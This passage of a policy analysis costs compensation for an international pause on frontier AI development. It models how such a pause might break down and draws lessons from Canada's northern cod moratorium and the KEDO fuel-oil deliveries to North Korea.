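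Kokotajlo has no strong opinion on what concessions the two governments should trade. Plan A requires companies to publish their research methods, so they would lose trade secrets. In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, another co-author accepts that the companies might have a legal case for compensation, but gives no figure. The accounts of the plan do not mention a cash fund for states or estimate what each state would lose by waiting until 2040.

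The pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, 80,000 Hours reports. Alexander says governments should give AI systems powers such as control of nuclear weapons only once they are very certain the systems are aligned. The AI Futures Project guesses this could be around 2040. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the scenario, but Alexander says this is just for the sake of the story. He says people should wait until 2100 if the aligned systems advise it.

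Plan A is a conditional halt with a target date. A fund paying $10 billion a year from 2035 would spend $50 billion by 2040 and $650 billion by 2100. The payments through 2100 would have a present value of $286 billion in 2035.

The plan's supporters doubt that a pause could last that long. Alexander wants the main work finished within a decade or two, mainly because international agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties together lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The plan also assumes that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips. Alexander reports an estimate that a secret project using those chips would need more than ten years to become decisive, so a longer pause would also face that danger.

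Kokotajlo's team has run about ten war games that began with the United States and China agreeing in principle to something like Plan A. In roughly two of them, researchers made little progress on alignment over several years, and then a new US administration abandoned the slowdown and raced to superintelligence. Ten games among invited players cannot show how often this would happen, but they illustrate how a change of government could end a pause before it achieved its purpose, whatever end date the agreement set.

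A pause could also outlast its set term. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down frontier development altogether. A funder that had budgeted for a five-year pause could then face a much longer one.

### Why a pause could become harder to hold

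Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Either could cheat by secretly restarting development, and the agreement deters this only if the other country has time to find out and respond.

At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so the leader would have 12 months to respond. Catching up takes longer than the follower's six-month lag because the follower gets about 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

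Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because returns diminish. A follower that started cheating 12 months into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after 24 months would catch up in 5.7. The time to respond has halved, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

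Inspectors have to find cheating sooner when there is less time to respond. If they would discover a secret programme at a rate of m per month, and w months are available to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan shows that cheating stops being worthwhile once m reaches ξ/w, where ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat.

ξ comes from the payoffs Gan assigns to each outcome. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an open race 1.0, and successful cheating 3.2. These payoffs give a ξ of about 0.383, so deterrence requires a discovery rate of about 0.032 per month at the start and 0.067 after two years.

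Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and will not spend more than that on monitoring. Monitoring costs 27 times the discovery rate, so the highest rate either country will pay for is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. At that rate, deterrence works only if the time to respond is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

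| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, which reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what each country will pay for monitoring. The figure for cheaper monitoring has a different meaning from the others because Gan's example is a planned pause of 36 months. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

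All these dates depend on illustrative inputs. Gan had no evidence of how much countries value survival or controlling AI, and describes the dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The model also leaves out repeated renewals and renegotiation, which might keep a real agreement going. It assumes a temporary lead is valuable in itself, although in the example the original leader would still reach the final level of AI first. When Gan replaces the assumed risks of catastrophe with those from the model's simulations, cooperation is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

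The direction of the effect is more credible than the dates, but other factors could offset it. Kokotajlo argues that Plan A would become more stable with time, because a breakdown would trigger the destruction of data centres built since the deal, and the damage to both economies would be greater the later this happened. Gan assumes that the gains from cooperation stay fixed, but acknowledges that growing gains could make up for the shrinking time to respond. A pause that allowed rapid economic growth might therefore hold for longer than one that stopped most of the benefits of AI.

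Compensation could also extend a pause. If the leader would win 55% of the control over AI in a race, instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last month in which cooperation is supportable falls from 18.9 to 10.8. Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.06 on Gan's payoff scale, which makes their gains from cooperation equal. By Gan's formulas, cooperation is then supportable until about month 15 if the follower loses the money when it cheats successfully, or about month 13 if it keeps the money. Yearly payments are closer to the second case, because a follower that cheats continues to receive them until inspectors catch it.

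A fund that also paid for inspections could not budget a flat sum for them. In the basic example, the discovery rate needed for deterrence rises by about 70% in the first 18 months, and Gan assumes costs rise in proportion.

The accumulated computing power also shortens the delay the funder pays for. In Gan's model, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists lasts 18 months at full speed. After a five-year pause at the start of that period, research capacity would be 32 times as high, and the same progress would take about one month. The 60-month pause would therefore delay AI that surpasses human scientists by only 43 months. The funder would have spent $50 billion on about three and a half years of delay, even without the deliberate preparation for a restart that Finke fears.

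*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this extra computing power "dry tinder" because it would make a race after a breakdown faster and more dangerous. Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily attack them. Each side would destroy its own centres if the deal collapsed. This might prevent a faster race after an open breakdown, but inspectors would still have to discover a secret breach before anyone could act on it.

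### Success, breakdown and the expected bill

Finke distinguishes leaving an agreement because it has achieved its purpose from leaving although it has not. The costing formula adds the yearly rates of these two endings, λₛ for success and λ_b for breakdown. The chance that the pause ends in success is λₛ/(λₛ + λ_b).

The Plan A team has published one co-author's estimate that an international slowdown would have about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. This is a personal judgement, and some forms of degradation might not stop compensation payments. If we use it to set a constant breakdown rate, λ_b is about 0.07 per year, and a deal made in 2029 would have a 47% chance of surviving until 2040.

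Suppose a fund promised in 2029 to pay $10 billion a year during the pause from 2035 to 2040. If the deal were certain to hold, the promise would have a present value of $39 billion at signing. The estimated breakdown rate lowers the expected present value to $22 billion, because the deal might collapse before the payments start or before they finish.

The effect on an open-ended halt depends on how hard the lifting criteria are to meet. The next table uses the same breakdown rate and assumes that payments begin immediately and stop when the halt ends, whether because the criteria are met or because it breaks down. The last column divides the expected bill by the chance of success, which gives the average spending per successful halt over many hypothetical attempts.

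| Average time needed to meet the criteria | Expected bill with no risk of breakdown | Expected bill with the risk | Chance of success | Expected bill per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $43bn | $33bn | 74% | $45bn |
| 10 years | $77bn | $50bn | 59% | $85bn |
| 20 years | $125bn | $67bn | 42% | $160bn |

The risk that the pause breaks down lowers the expected bill by 23% if the criteria would take five years to meet on average, and by 46% if they would take 20. The usual estimate is therefore most misleading for the hardest safety problems, because the pause has more time to break down. In the bottom row, the pause is more likely to break down than to succeed, which a legislature could not tell from the $67 billion figure alone.

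A constant breakdown rate is a simplification. If Gan is right, the rate could be low at first and then rise as the time to respond shrinks. In the extreme case, where a halt was certain to collapse after 18.9 months, compensation would have a present value of only about $15 billion, but the payments would achieve nothing lasting if the lifting criteria required several years of safety research. If Kokotajlo is right that the parties would have more to lose each year, the breakdown rate would fall with time, and expected compensation would rise because more halts would last long enough to succeed.

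If the pause succeeds, a country receiving compensation can restart its AI industry under agreed conditions. If the pause breaks down, that country may have fallen behind another that cheated or prepared better, and its compensation stops just as it needs money to catch up. Unless its contract covers a breakdown, it has another reason to keep its laboratories ready to restart.

If payments stop whenever the halt does, a breakdown also saves the funder money. The contract could offset this by requiring a final payment if the halt broke down. If the criteria took ten years to meet on average, a final payment of $20 billion would raise the expected bill from $50 billion to $57 billion. Cancelling the saving completely would take a final payment of about $77 billion, the expected bill for a halt that could not break down. A funder would probably not agree to owe that much for a breakdown caused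 by another state, and a funder that caused the breakdown itself might refuse to pay at all.

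## Canada's cod moratorium, planned for two years and lifted after 32

Canada's closure of its northern cod fishery began with a set end date but lasted 16 times as long as planned. Northern cod live off the north and east coasts of Newfoundland and Labrador. On 2 July 1992, the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery for two years because the stock was collapsing. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans later reported that people widely accepted this timetable and expected to fish again in the 1994 season. The government set up the Northern Cod Adjustment and Recovery Program (NCARP) to support displaced workers until then, and added a second programme in 1993 as it closed other fisheries.

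There were already reasons to doubt the two-year forecast. In 1990, an independent panel confirmed that fishing was killing far more cod than government scientists had believed, and ministers then cut the quota by less than the panel advised. The stock kept shrinking after the closure. Both support programmes ran out on 15 May 1994, with almost the whole groundfish industry (cod, haddock and other species that live near the seabed) shut. The cod moratorium no longer had an end date, which made it a conditional halt.

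### Income support takes the retraining money

The government's next programme was The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS), with a budget of C$1.9 billion for the five years to May 1999. (All amounts in this section are in Canadian dollars.) It paid former fishers and fish-plant workers $211 to $382 a week, depending on their earlier unemployment benefits, and required them to take part in counselling, training or community work. The government also planned to buy back fishing licences and shrink the industry, which had too many boats even before the collapse.

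The committee reports that officials planned for 26,500 clients. Human Resources Development Canada's *Evaluation of The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS)* (1998) puts the forecast at 30,000. Either figure was much too low, since about 52,000 people applied and 40,025 qualified, nearly 28,000 of them in Newfoundland and Labrador.

The government kept the total at $1.9 billion and moved money from retraining to income support. Income support was a weekly payment to everyone who qualified, while officials could cancel training courses.

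| Part of the TAGS budget | Original plan, 1994 | Estimate, autumn 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Income support | $689m | $1,300m |
| Retraining and job projects | $747m | $285m |
| Administration | $80m | $66m |

In February 1995, ministers dropped the rule that every client had to be active, and officials then expected activity only from people they had identified as likely to find other work. The change did not save enough. In July 1996, officials estimated that income support would cost another $900 million by May 1999, and they had $400 million left. The government covered $330 million of the gap by closing the training programmes to new entrants and cutting administration, and decided to cover the other $170 million by ending TAGS early. Payments stopped on 29 August 1998, more than eight months ahead of schedule, while the northern cod fishery was still closed.

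The fixed budget capped the government's liability, but recipients learned about the cap too late. Officials had written to about 40,000 people confirming their weekly payment and how long they could expect to receive it. Lawrence O'Brien, the member of Parliament for Labrador, told the Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans (1997) that some constituents had taken out loans before the government cut the programme short. Kenneth Kerr, an official who helped design the programme, replied that the payments had always depended on Parliament allocating the money. Some recipients disagreed, and the courts were by then considering what the letters meant. Because the letters gave an end date, the commitment the government cut short was for at most five years rather than open-ended.

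### How much each mistake cost

The government misjudged both how long the closure would last and how many people it would have to pay. A rough calculation can separate the costs of the two errors.

Opposition members of Parliament said in October 1997 that 76% of TAGS money had gone to income support. That share of the full budget is about $1.44 billion. Under the 1992 plan, the government would have owed none of it, because people would have been fishing again by the time TAGS began. The table shows what the government would have spent if the number of clients had matched the forecast, assuming that each client cost the same.

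| | Using the forecast of 26,500 | Using the forecast of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the longer closure for the forecast number of clients | $0.96bn | $1.08bn |
| Cost of the additional clients | $0.49bn | $0.36bn |

The mistake about duration therefore cost two to three times as much as the mistake about numbers. The top row is somewhat too high as a measure of the cod forecast alone, because some clients had worked in other fisheries that the government closed after July 1992.

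TAGS also overspent its own plan, which already allowed for five years of payments. Denis Desautels, Canada's Auditor General, told the Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans (1997) that the forecasts of client numbers were very low because officials had not done enough analysis. By autumn 1995, officials expected to spend $1.3 billion instead of the original $689 million. The extra clients explain only part of this increase, since raising the original amount in proportion to the number of clients gives between $920 million and $1.04 billion. The remaining $260 million to $380 million came from higher spending per client.

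The evaluation contains a likely reason. Planners had assumed that about 10,000 of their 30,000 clients would need little further help, because they would retire, sell their licences or receive only short transitional payments. About 3,500 people were on transitional payments and 1,500 retired or gave up their licences, which left roughly 35,000 on the programme for the longer term instead of the planned 20,000. Even if planners forecast enrolment correctly, a fund could still run out of money if fewer recipients left than expected.

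### Who left and who waited

Human Resources Development Canada's evaluators counted people as having left the groundfish industry if they earned, without TAGS, at least 80% of their former income and depended on unemployment insurance for no larger a share of their income than before the closure. By the end of 1996, 10,635 clients met both conditions. Including retirees, about 12,000 people had left and 28,000 had not.

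Even 12,000 is a generous count, because about 9,600 of these people had moved into other fisheries, and most of them were ready to return to groundfish if it reopened. Crab was the most important of these other catches in Newfoundland. Only 1,040 clients, or 3%, met the conditions with a main job outside fishing. The government later put the number who had left at 15,000, including 3,400 who left after help from TAGS.

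Of the 28,000 who had not left, the evaluators found that about 10,500 planned to stay in the fishery, and very few of these had taken any training. Another 4,800 had trained for something else but could not find enough work, and about 3,600 had no clear plans. In surveys of all clients in 1995 and 1996, about half expected to be fishing or working in a fish plant in 2000.

Official messages probably encouraged some of this waiting. Under the plan for TAGS, the federal government would quickly name the fishers who had a future in the industry, and the provinces would do the same for fish plants. The federal government took until well into 1995 to settle its criteria, and Newfoundland did not announce its decisions on plants until 1997. Desautels told the committee that fishers and plant workers put off decisions in the meantime. Many plant owners wanted to keep their workforces and avoided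 telling workers that their jobs were unlikely to return. The evaluators found that workers whose employers did tell them this clearly were much more likely to accept that they had to move on.

That is the best evidence that expecting a short halt makes people wait, but it does not isolate the effect of Crosbie's two-year forecast. The evaluators' main surveys began in October 1995, more than a year after the forecast had proved wrong, and nobody could compare these workers with a similar group who had been told in 1992 to expect the halt to last decades.

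Many clients also had good reasons to stay whatever the government said. Almost three-quarters had not finished high school, half were 40 or older, and most lived in places with few other jobs. Moving could mean selling a house in a village whose main industry had closed. Fishers feared losing their licences if they took other work.

The evidence on whether longer support made people wait longer is mixed. About 10% of clients with less than three years of benefits moved to another community, compared with 3% of those with more than four years, which fits the idea that longer support discouraged moving. But only 11% of clients whose benefits ran out in 1996 met the evaluators' conditions for having left the industry, compared with 30% of those covered until 1998 or 1999. Occupation may explain much of this difference, because fishers tended to qualify for longer support and could switch to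 crab or lobster more easily than plant workers could find a new plant.

The support did make it more expensive to persuade people to leave. The Auditor General of Canada's *Fisheries and Oceans Canada*, an audit chapter from 1997, reports that the government bought back 478 licences under TAGS for $59.7 million. About 38% of that, or $23 million, compensated owners for the future TAGS benefits they would lose by selling. Only 333 fishers took early retirement, partly because fishers could get similar money from income support and keep their licences. The weekly rate did not fall over time, so recipients lost no more by waiting another year than by waiting the first. An AI compensation fund that paid states only while they could still build frontier AI would give them the same incentive to keep that ability.

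### The defence of income support

David Good, a senior official at Human Resources Development Canada, accepted most of the Auditor General's criticisms but asked the committee to remember that people had lost their livelihood and many still hoped the fish would come back. The department's first priority was making sure these people could meet their basic needs. Staff processed the 52,000 applications within a few months, for what the evaluators called the largest programme of its kind in Canadian history.

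Desautels did not dispute this. Some news reports had suggested that the Auditor General thought income support was a mistake, but Desautels told the committee that this was "certainly not the case". He criticized the government for largely failing to shrink the industry and move people into other work, as it had also promised, after spending more than $3 billion on the groundfish crisis since it began.

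Protecting the retraining budget might not have changed much. The evaluators concluded that most clients could not have become self-sufficient outside the groundfish industry with the time and money TAGS had. Many needed basic schooling before they could start a skills course, and there were too few jobs for them afterward. Some clients thought only their children would make the change. On this view, the planners were wrong to expect a quick transition, and the retraining money went to income support because people still needed something to live on.

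### A final payment instead of a forecast

By 1998, the government had stopped planning around a reopening. On 19 June, it announced another $730 million for restructuring and adjustment, including a final cash payment to recipients. In October, a government speaker told Parliament it would be "a long time, if ever" before the stocks returned (openparliament.ca, 1998).

The government could calculate the cost of a final payment without knowing when the fishery would reopen. TAGS had spent an average of about $340 million a year on income support, so the whole $730 million package cost about as much as 26 months of that support. Continuing to pay at the same rate until the moratorium ended in 2024, almost 26 years later, would have cost nearly $9 billion, minus the savings as many recipients retired or died.

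Desautels (1999) was fairly satisfied with how the government had planned the new measures. Officials had better information than in 1994, the eligibility rules were clear, and each department knew what it was responsible for. It was too early to tell whether the measures would work. In the same testimony, Desautels was much harsher about some $150 million in TAGS grants and contributions. More than half of the agreements auditors examined had been signed after the projects started, and officials had paid claims that lacked supporting documents.

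A single payment spared recipients the risk that the government would break another promise halfway through. It also moved the whole risk of a longer closure to them, since anyone who spent the money while waiting for the cod to return would get nothing more from that payment.

### Had the cod recovered by 2024?

The government ended the moratorium on 26 June 2024 and set a quota of 18,000 tonnes for the season (Government of Canada, 2024). In the 1980s, it had allowed annual catches of 250,000 tonnes (Ljunggren, 2024, *Canada Reopens Cod Fishery After 32-Year Pause To Replenish Stocks*).

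Ending the moratorium was a smaller change than it sounded, because the government had already been allowing a limited fishery. A witness told the Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans (2024) that the maximum catch in 2023 was 12,999 tonnes. Ending the moratorium therefore raised the quota by about 5,000 tonnes and changed the fishery's legal status. A speaker at a parliamentary hearing in October 2024 complained that the moratorium had ended through "a switch of a single word", with "commercial" replacing "sentinel" (openparliament.ca).

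National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* describes a May 2024 briefing note in which the fisheries department recommended keeping the moratorium on scientific grounds. Political advisers in the minister's office argued that reopening would be a political victory. The fish harvesters' union opposed the way the minister reopened the fishery and challenged it in court. FFAW-Unifor's *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024) says the minister had three options and rejected the recommended one, a more limited "stewardship" fishery.

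Official assessments of the stock have since improved quickly. The Government of Canada's *Contributing to a stronger economy for Newfoundland and Labrador* (2025) said that the stock had been stable since 2017 and was larger than the 2024 assessment had shown. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimates that the total weight of fish old enough to breed is 2.3 times the limit below which the stock would be in serious trouble, and that there is a 70% chance the stock is in the "healthy zone". The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) calls this the first healthy rating since 1992 and announces a quota increase from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes.

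Critics reply that the limit changed more than the stock did. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* attributes most of the better rating to a lower limit and a higher estimate of the existing stock. A fact sheet distributed through GlobeNewswire puts the old limit at about 790,000 tonnes and today's stock at about 540,000. If that stock is 2.3 times the new limit, the new limit is about 235,000 tonnes, less than a third of the old one.

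The lower limit may be right, and the government says its approach is based on peer-reviewed science. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, accepts that the stock is now in the healthy zone but calls the recovery fragile. It wanted the government to keep the total catch, including recreational fishing, at about 43,000 tonnes until the stock had grown for longer.

A compensation contract tied to lifting criteria would need to specify which version of the criteria applies. If Canada had agreed to pay fishers until the stock rose above the limit, it could have stopped by now under the new figure but would still be paying under the old one.

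## Fuel oil for North Korea's reactor freeze, 1994 to 2002

The Canadians paid during the cod moratorium could do little when their government cut the payments short, but North Korea was a hostile state that could restart its reactors. Under the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States dated 21 October 1994, it froze reactors that could supply plutonium for nuclear weapons. In return, the United States agreed to arrange two reactors of another type, and free fuel oil every year until the first of them was finished. Its completion kept being delayed, which extended the commitment to supply oil.

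### The terms of the deal

The United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in 1995 to carry out the deal. According to KEDO, the freeze covered a working 5-megawatt reactor, two unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts, and a partly built plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. These reactors used graphite to slow neutrons. The deal would replace them with light-water reactors, whose spent fuel is much harder to turn into weapons.

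Under the *Agreed Framework*, the United States would "make arrangements to offset the energy foregone due to the freeze". Deliveries of heavy oil, a cheap fuel for power stations, would reach "a rate of 500,000 tons annually" and continue "pending completion of the first LWR unit" (light-water reactor). The oil clause has no end date, although the clause on the reactors, reproduced in the peace-agreement database PA-X, has "a target date of 2003".

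The negotiators did not measure North Korea's loss very closely. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil was what one North Korean power station, at Sonbong, would burn in a year at full capacity, though it ran at about 40%. Almost all the lost generating capacity was in two unfinished reactors. The United States was paying for electricity that nobody had yet produced, just as an AI fund would pay for the benefits of models that nobody had trained.

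Once the first light-water reactor was complete, the freeze would have stayed in place and North Korea would have had to start dismantling its old plants, finishing by the time the second reactor was ready. Before the first reactor was finished, it could keep the plants intact, so the oil paid for a pause that North Korea could reverse.

### Why the reactors took so long

KEDO broke ground at the site in August 1997, but its main construction contract took effect only in February 2000. Workers began digging the foundations in September 2001 (KEDO annual report, 2002). By then the 2003 target could no longer be met. The first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

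North Korea caused some of the delay. In April 2000, it withdrew about half of its 185 workers because it and KEDO had not agreed on the workers' contract terms. KEDO later brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan. KEDO also could not ship the main nuclear components until North Korea had satisfied the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about its past plutonium production. Nuclear Engineering International's *Another KEDO delay* reports that satisfying the agency would take three to five years even with full cooperation, and that North Korea was refusing to let the agency start.

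Every year of delay, whoever caused it, added 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil to what KEDO owed. North Korea could prolong its oil supply by obstructing construction of the reactors, but it would also wait longer for the reactors, which were worth far more than the oil.

The funders' incentives were not much better. South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay nearly all of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost, while the United States paid for most of the oil. At the 3% discount rate used earlier, postponing $4.6 billion of spending by a year saves up to $138 million, more than a year's oil ever cost. The saving would be smaller if North Korea repaid the reactor loans, as it had agreed to do. There is no sign that Seoul or Tokyo delayed the work to save money, but they had little financial reason to hurry, and most of the cost of waiting fell on Washington. An AI fund could have the same problem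 if one group of states financed the safety research needed to end a halt and another group paid the compensation.

### Deliveries, cost and price

KEDO's obligation was in tonnes of oil, so its dollar cost depended on oil prices. The table combines figures from GAO and KEDO. Costs include freight and, in most rows, interest and other charges.

| Period | Tonnes delivered | Cost | Cost per tonne |
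|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Oct 1995 | 150,393 | $15.8m | $105 |
| Nov 1995–Oct 1996 | 500,000 | $67.4m | $135 |
| Nov 1996–Jan 1998 | 500,327 | $65.0m | $130 |
| Feb 1998–Feb 1999 | 499,910 | $48.7m | $97 |
| Mar–Jul 1999 | 246,777 | $25.5m | $104 |
| Aug–Dec 1999 (estimate) | 253,000 | $31m | $123 |
| 2000 (tonnage estimated) | 395,000 | $78.9m | $200 |
| 2001 | 559,613 | $92.0m | $164 |

The estimate for late 1999 assumes that KEDO completed that year's 500,000 tonnes by December and paid the August price throughout. The tonnage for 2000 is the year's allotment minus the 105,278 tonnes that did not arrive until early 2001. With these estimates, the deliveries add up to 3.10 million tonnes, which matches KEDO's total.

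The price of the oil changed quickly. Cargo records in *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework*, a 1998 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing transcript, show that KEDO paid $126 a tonne before freight in October 1996 and $67.90 in March 1998. By 2000, the average was $180. A promise of a fixed dollar amount would have put the risk of price changes on North Korea. An AI fund that promised a set amount of computing power would take on a similar risk, because it would have to buy chips or rent data centres at that year's prices.

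Forecasters had to guess both the price and the duration. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997) estimated that all the oil would cost between $407 million and about $470 million, assuming a price of $130 a tonne and completion of the first reactor in 2001 or 2002. GAO warned that nobody could predict the price with any confidence and that KEDO had no agreed construction schedule. By the end of 2001, KEDO had spent about $424 million, which was already within GAO's range for the entire obligation, though workers had started digging the foundations only four months earlier.

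The cost of further delay depends on which year's price is used:

| Cost per tonne | One more year | Five more years, from 2003 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| $97, as in 1998 | $49m | $244m |
| $130, as in 1997 | $65m | $325m |
| $164, as in 2001 | $82m | $411m |
| $200, as in 2000 | $100m | $500m |

If KEDO had kept delivering through 2008 at the 2001 cost, the total would have reached about $1 billion, more than twice GAO's higher estimate. Nearly three-quarters of the increase would have come from the six extra years, and most of the rest from higher oil prices. These sums are undiscounted and assume the reactor would have met its revised date, which was the earliest likely date.

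### Yearly votes for an obligation with no end date

In January 1995, Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, told Congress that the United States would probably contribute $20 million to $30 million a year. He called this "my own expectation" and assumed that other countries would pay the rest. Senator Craig Thomas, who chaired the 1998 hearing, remembered a promise that the cost would never exceed $30 million. Some of the legislators voting on the money had come to see the forecast as a limit on liability, although nothing in the deal limited what KEDO owed.

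Other countries gave less than Christopher had hoped. Rust Deming, a State Department official, told the senators that the United States had approached 37 countries and that Kuwait had refused several times. The United States provided $133 million of the $207 million that KEDO had received for oil by July 1999. According to KEDO's accounts, total US contributions, including some for administration, rose from $22 million in 1996 to $50 million in 1998 and $75 million in 2001. The Congressional Research Service (2001) included the need to find about $60 million a year for the oil among the policy problems the deal had created.

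KEDO covered the gaps by borrowing. On 1 May 1997, it owed $46 million, of which $27 million was due to oil suppliers and $19 million was loans backed by a Japanese collateral fund. It began 1998 owing $47 million and reduced the debt to $21 million by 1999. After prices rose, it carried $34 million of unpaid oil bills into 2002. Interest on suppliers' credit cost over $2.2 million in 1997 alone, enough to buy about 17,000 tonnes of oil.

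When KEDO could not borrow enough, it delivered late. Each year's 500,000 tonnes was due by late October. KEDO met that deadline in 1996, the first full year, but finished the 1997 deliveries in January 1998 and the 1998 deliveries in February 1999. It was about four months late again with the oil for 2000 and 2001, and said high oil prices had made it harder to raise the money in time. Promising a fixed tonnage was meant to protect North Korea from changes in oil prices, but legislatures voted budgets in dollars, so North Korea bore part of the price risk through late deliveries.

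Members of Congress also attached conditions. For 1998, they offered an extra $10 million if other countries matched it. Deming said that almost all the foreign money had arrived before the offer and did not count towards the match, so the State Department was asking to release the grant anyway and to move money from its other programmes. For 1999, Congress threatened to withhold the $35 million the administration had requested, but then granted it. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block* reports that legislators also required the president to appoint a North Korea policy coordinator and send them reports.

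Some of these opponents objected to the deal itself, and a fixed end date would not have satisfied those who objected to paying North Korea at all. Congress had never voted on the deal as a treaty. The opening statement at a House hearing, *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea II*, included a complaint that Americans might not realise how much aid their country was sending, which came to more than $645 million since 1995, including food.

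The European Union came closest to a longer commitment. In December 2001, it extended its membership of KEDO by five years and planned to give up to €20 million a year. This was a looser version of the ozone fund's multi-year budget rounds. KEDO's accountants counted only the first payment, because the EU had not unconditionally committed the others.

### Complaints and a plant that could restart

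North Korean officials wanted KEDO to commit to specific delivery dates, including in future years. KEDO first gave them a provisional schedule in February 1999, more than four years into the deal. The schedule covered only deliveries up to that October, and KEDO warned in it that "the precise timing will depend upon the availability of funding", which legislatures had to approve.

A KEDO consultant estimated that 500,000 tonnes of the oil equalled 45% of North Korea's heavy fuel oil needs in 1996. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 November, 2002* (2002) reports that South Korea's state electricity company put KEDO's oil at about 10% of all the energy North Korea needed.

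In May 1998, with KEDO in debt and deliveries behind schedule, North Korea's foreign ministry warned of "unpredictably serious" consequences. North Korea then began maintenance at the frozen plutonium plant. Deming told the senators that IAEA inspectors were supervising the work and that it did not violate the deal. But maintenance keeps a plant usable, and Deming accepted that North Korea could unfreeze anything it had only frozen.

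Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated the deal for the United States, estimated that the stored spent fuel contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. North Korea therefore had a way to punish late payment, which an unpaid recipient under MIRI's draft AI treaty would not have. The threat may have worked. After the hearing, the administration told Congress that it was seeking to move another $27 million to the oil programme, and US contributions rose sharply in 1998 and 1999. Deliveries then became more regular, partly because falling oil prices helped KEDO.

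North Korea had reason to keep the old plants usable even if it did not plan to cheat. It had no court to sue in, and the largest benefit, the reactors, was years away. Dismantling the plants early would have left it dependent on the next vote in Congress. To the United States, keeping them usable looked like preparation for a breakout, and delays to the reactors prolonged that risk for both sides.

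### Why the deal collapsed

In October 2002, US officials said that North Korea had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea at first denied having said so. On 14 November, KEDO's executive board called the programme "a clear and serious violation" and suspended the oil, starting with the December shipment. Deliveries would resume only if North Korea took concrete steps to dismantle the programme completely. The board let a tanker already on its way unload its 47,000 tonnes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (2002).

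Four weeks later, North Korea said it would restart the frozen plants. It expelled the inspectors at the end of December and announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. KEDO suspended the reactor project later that year, after North Korea said it had extracted plutonium from the stored fuel (KEDO's *LWR Turnkey Contract*).

Covert enrichment best explains when the oil stopped, since the board ended deliveries about a month after the disclosure and gave enrichment as its reason. It also exposed a weakness in the deal's monitoring. Gallucci had told the senators in 1998 that the freeze covered a known set of facilities and that North Korea might have secret sites. But enrichment does not explain North Korea's motive. The country may never have intended to give up nuclear weapons, or it may have wanted insurance in case the Americans failed to deliver.

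Others put more weight on the change of US administration in 2001. The Los Angeles Times called the suspension a victory for hard-liners under President George W. Bush, and the board reached its decision only after a long internal debate. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reports that in January 2003 the administration offered to talk about how North Korea could meet its obligations but ruled out negotiating a new agreement. A different president might have continued the oil shipments during talks, and North Korea might then have left its plutonium plants frozen. But the new administration had kept funding the deal before the disclosure. KEDO's accounts show US contributions rising from $64 million in 2000 to $75 million in 2001, although the 2001 budget year had begun under President Clinton.

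North Korea complained that the United States had not delivered what it promised. Desaix Anderson, KEDO's director, said in 1998 that North Korean officials had objected to slow progress on the reactors, late oil and continuing US sanctions. They had also told him that some people in Pyongyang wanted to restart the nuclear programme because of the delays. By 2002 the complaint about the reactors had become much stronger, but the one about oil had become weaker. In 2001 North Korea burned about 453,000 tonnes of oil, less than KEDO delivered, and ended the year with 296,000 tonnes in storage, close to the most it said it could hold. Its stocks never fell below about five months' supply that year.

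The missing end date was probably a minor cause of the collapse. KEDO stopped the oil in 2002, before the original target date for the reactors, so the payments had not lasted longer than planned. KEDO's early debts came from an optimistic forecast of other countries' contributions and from budgets that Congress set one year at a time, and both would have caused trouble even under a fixed eight-year term.

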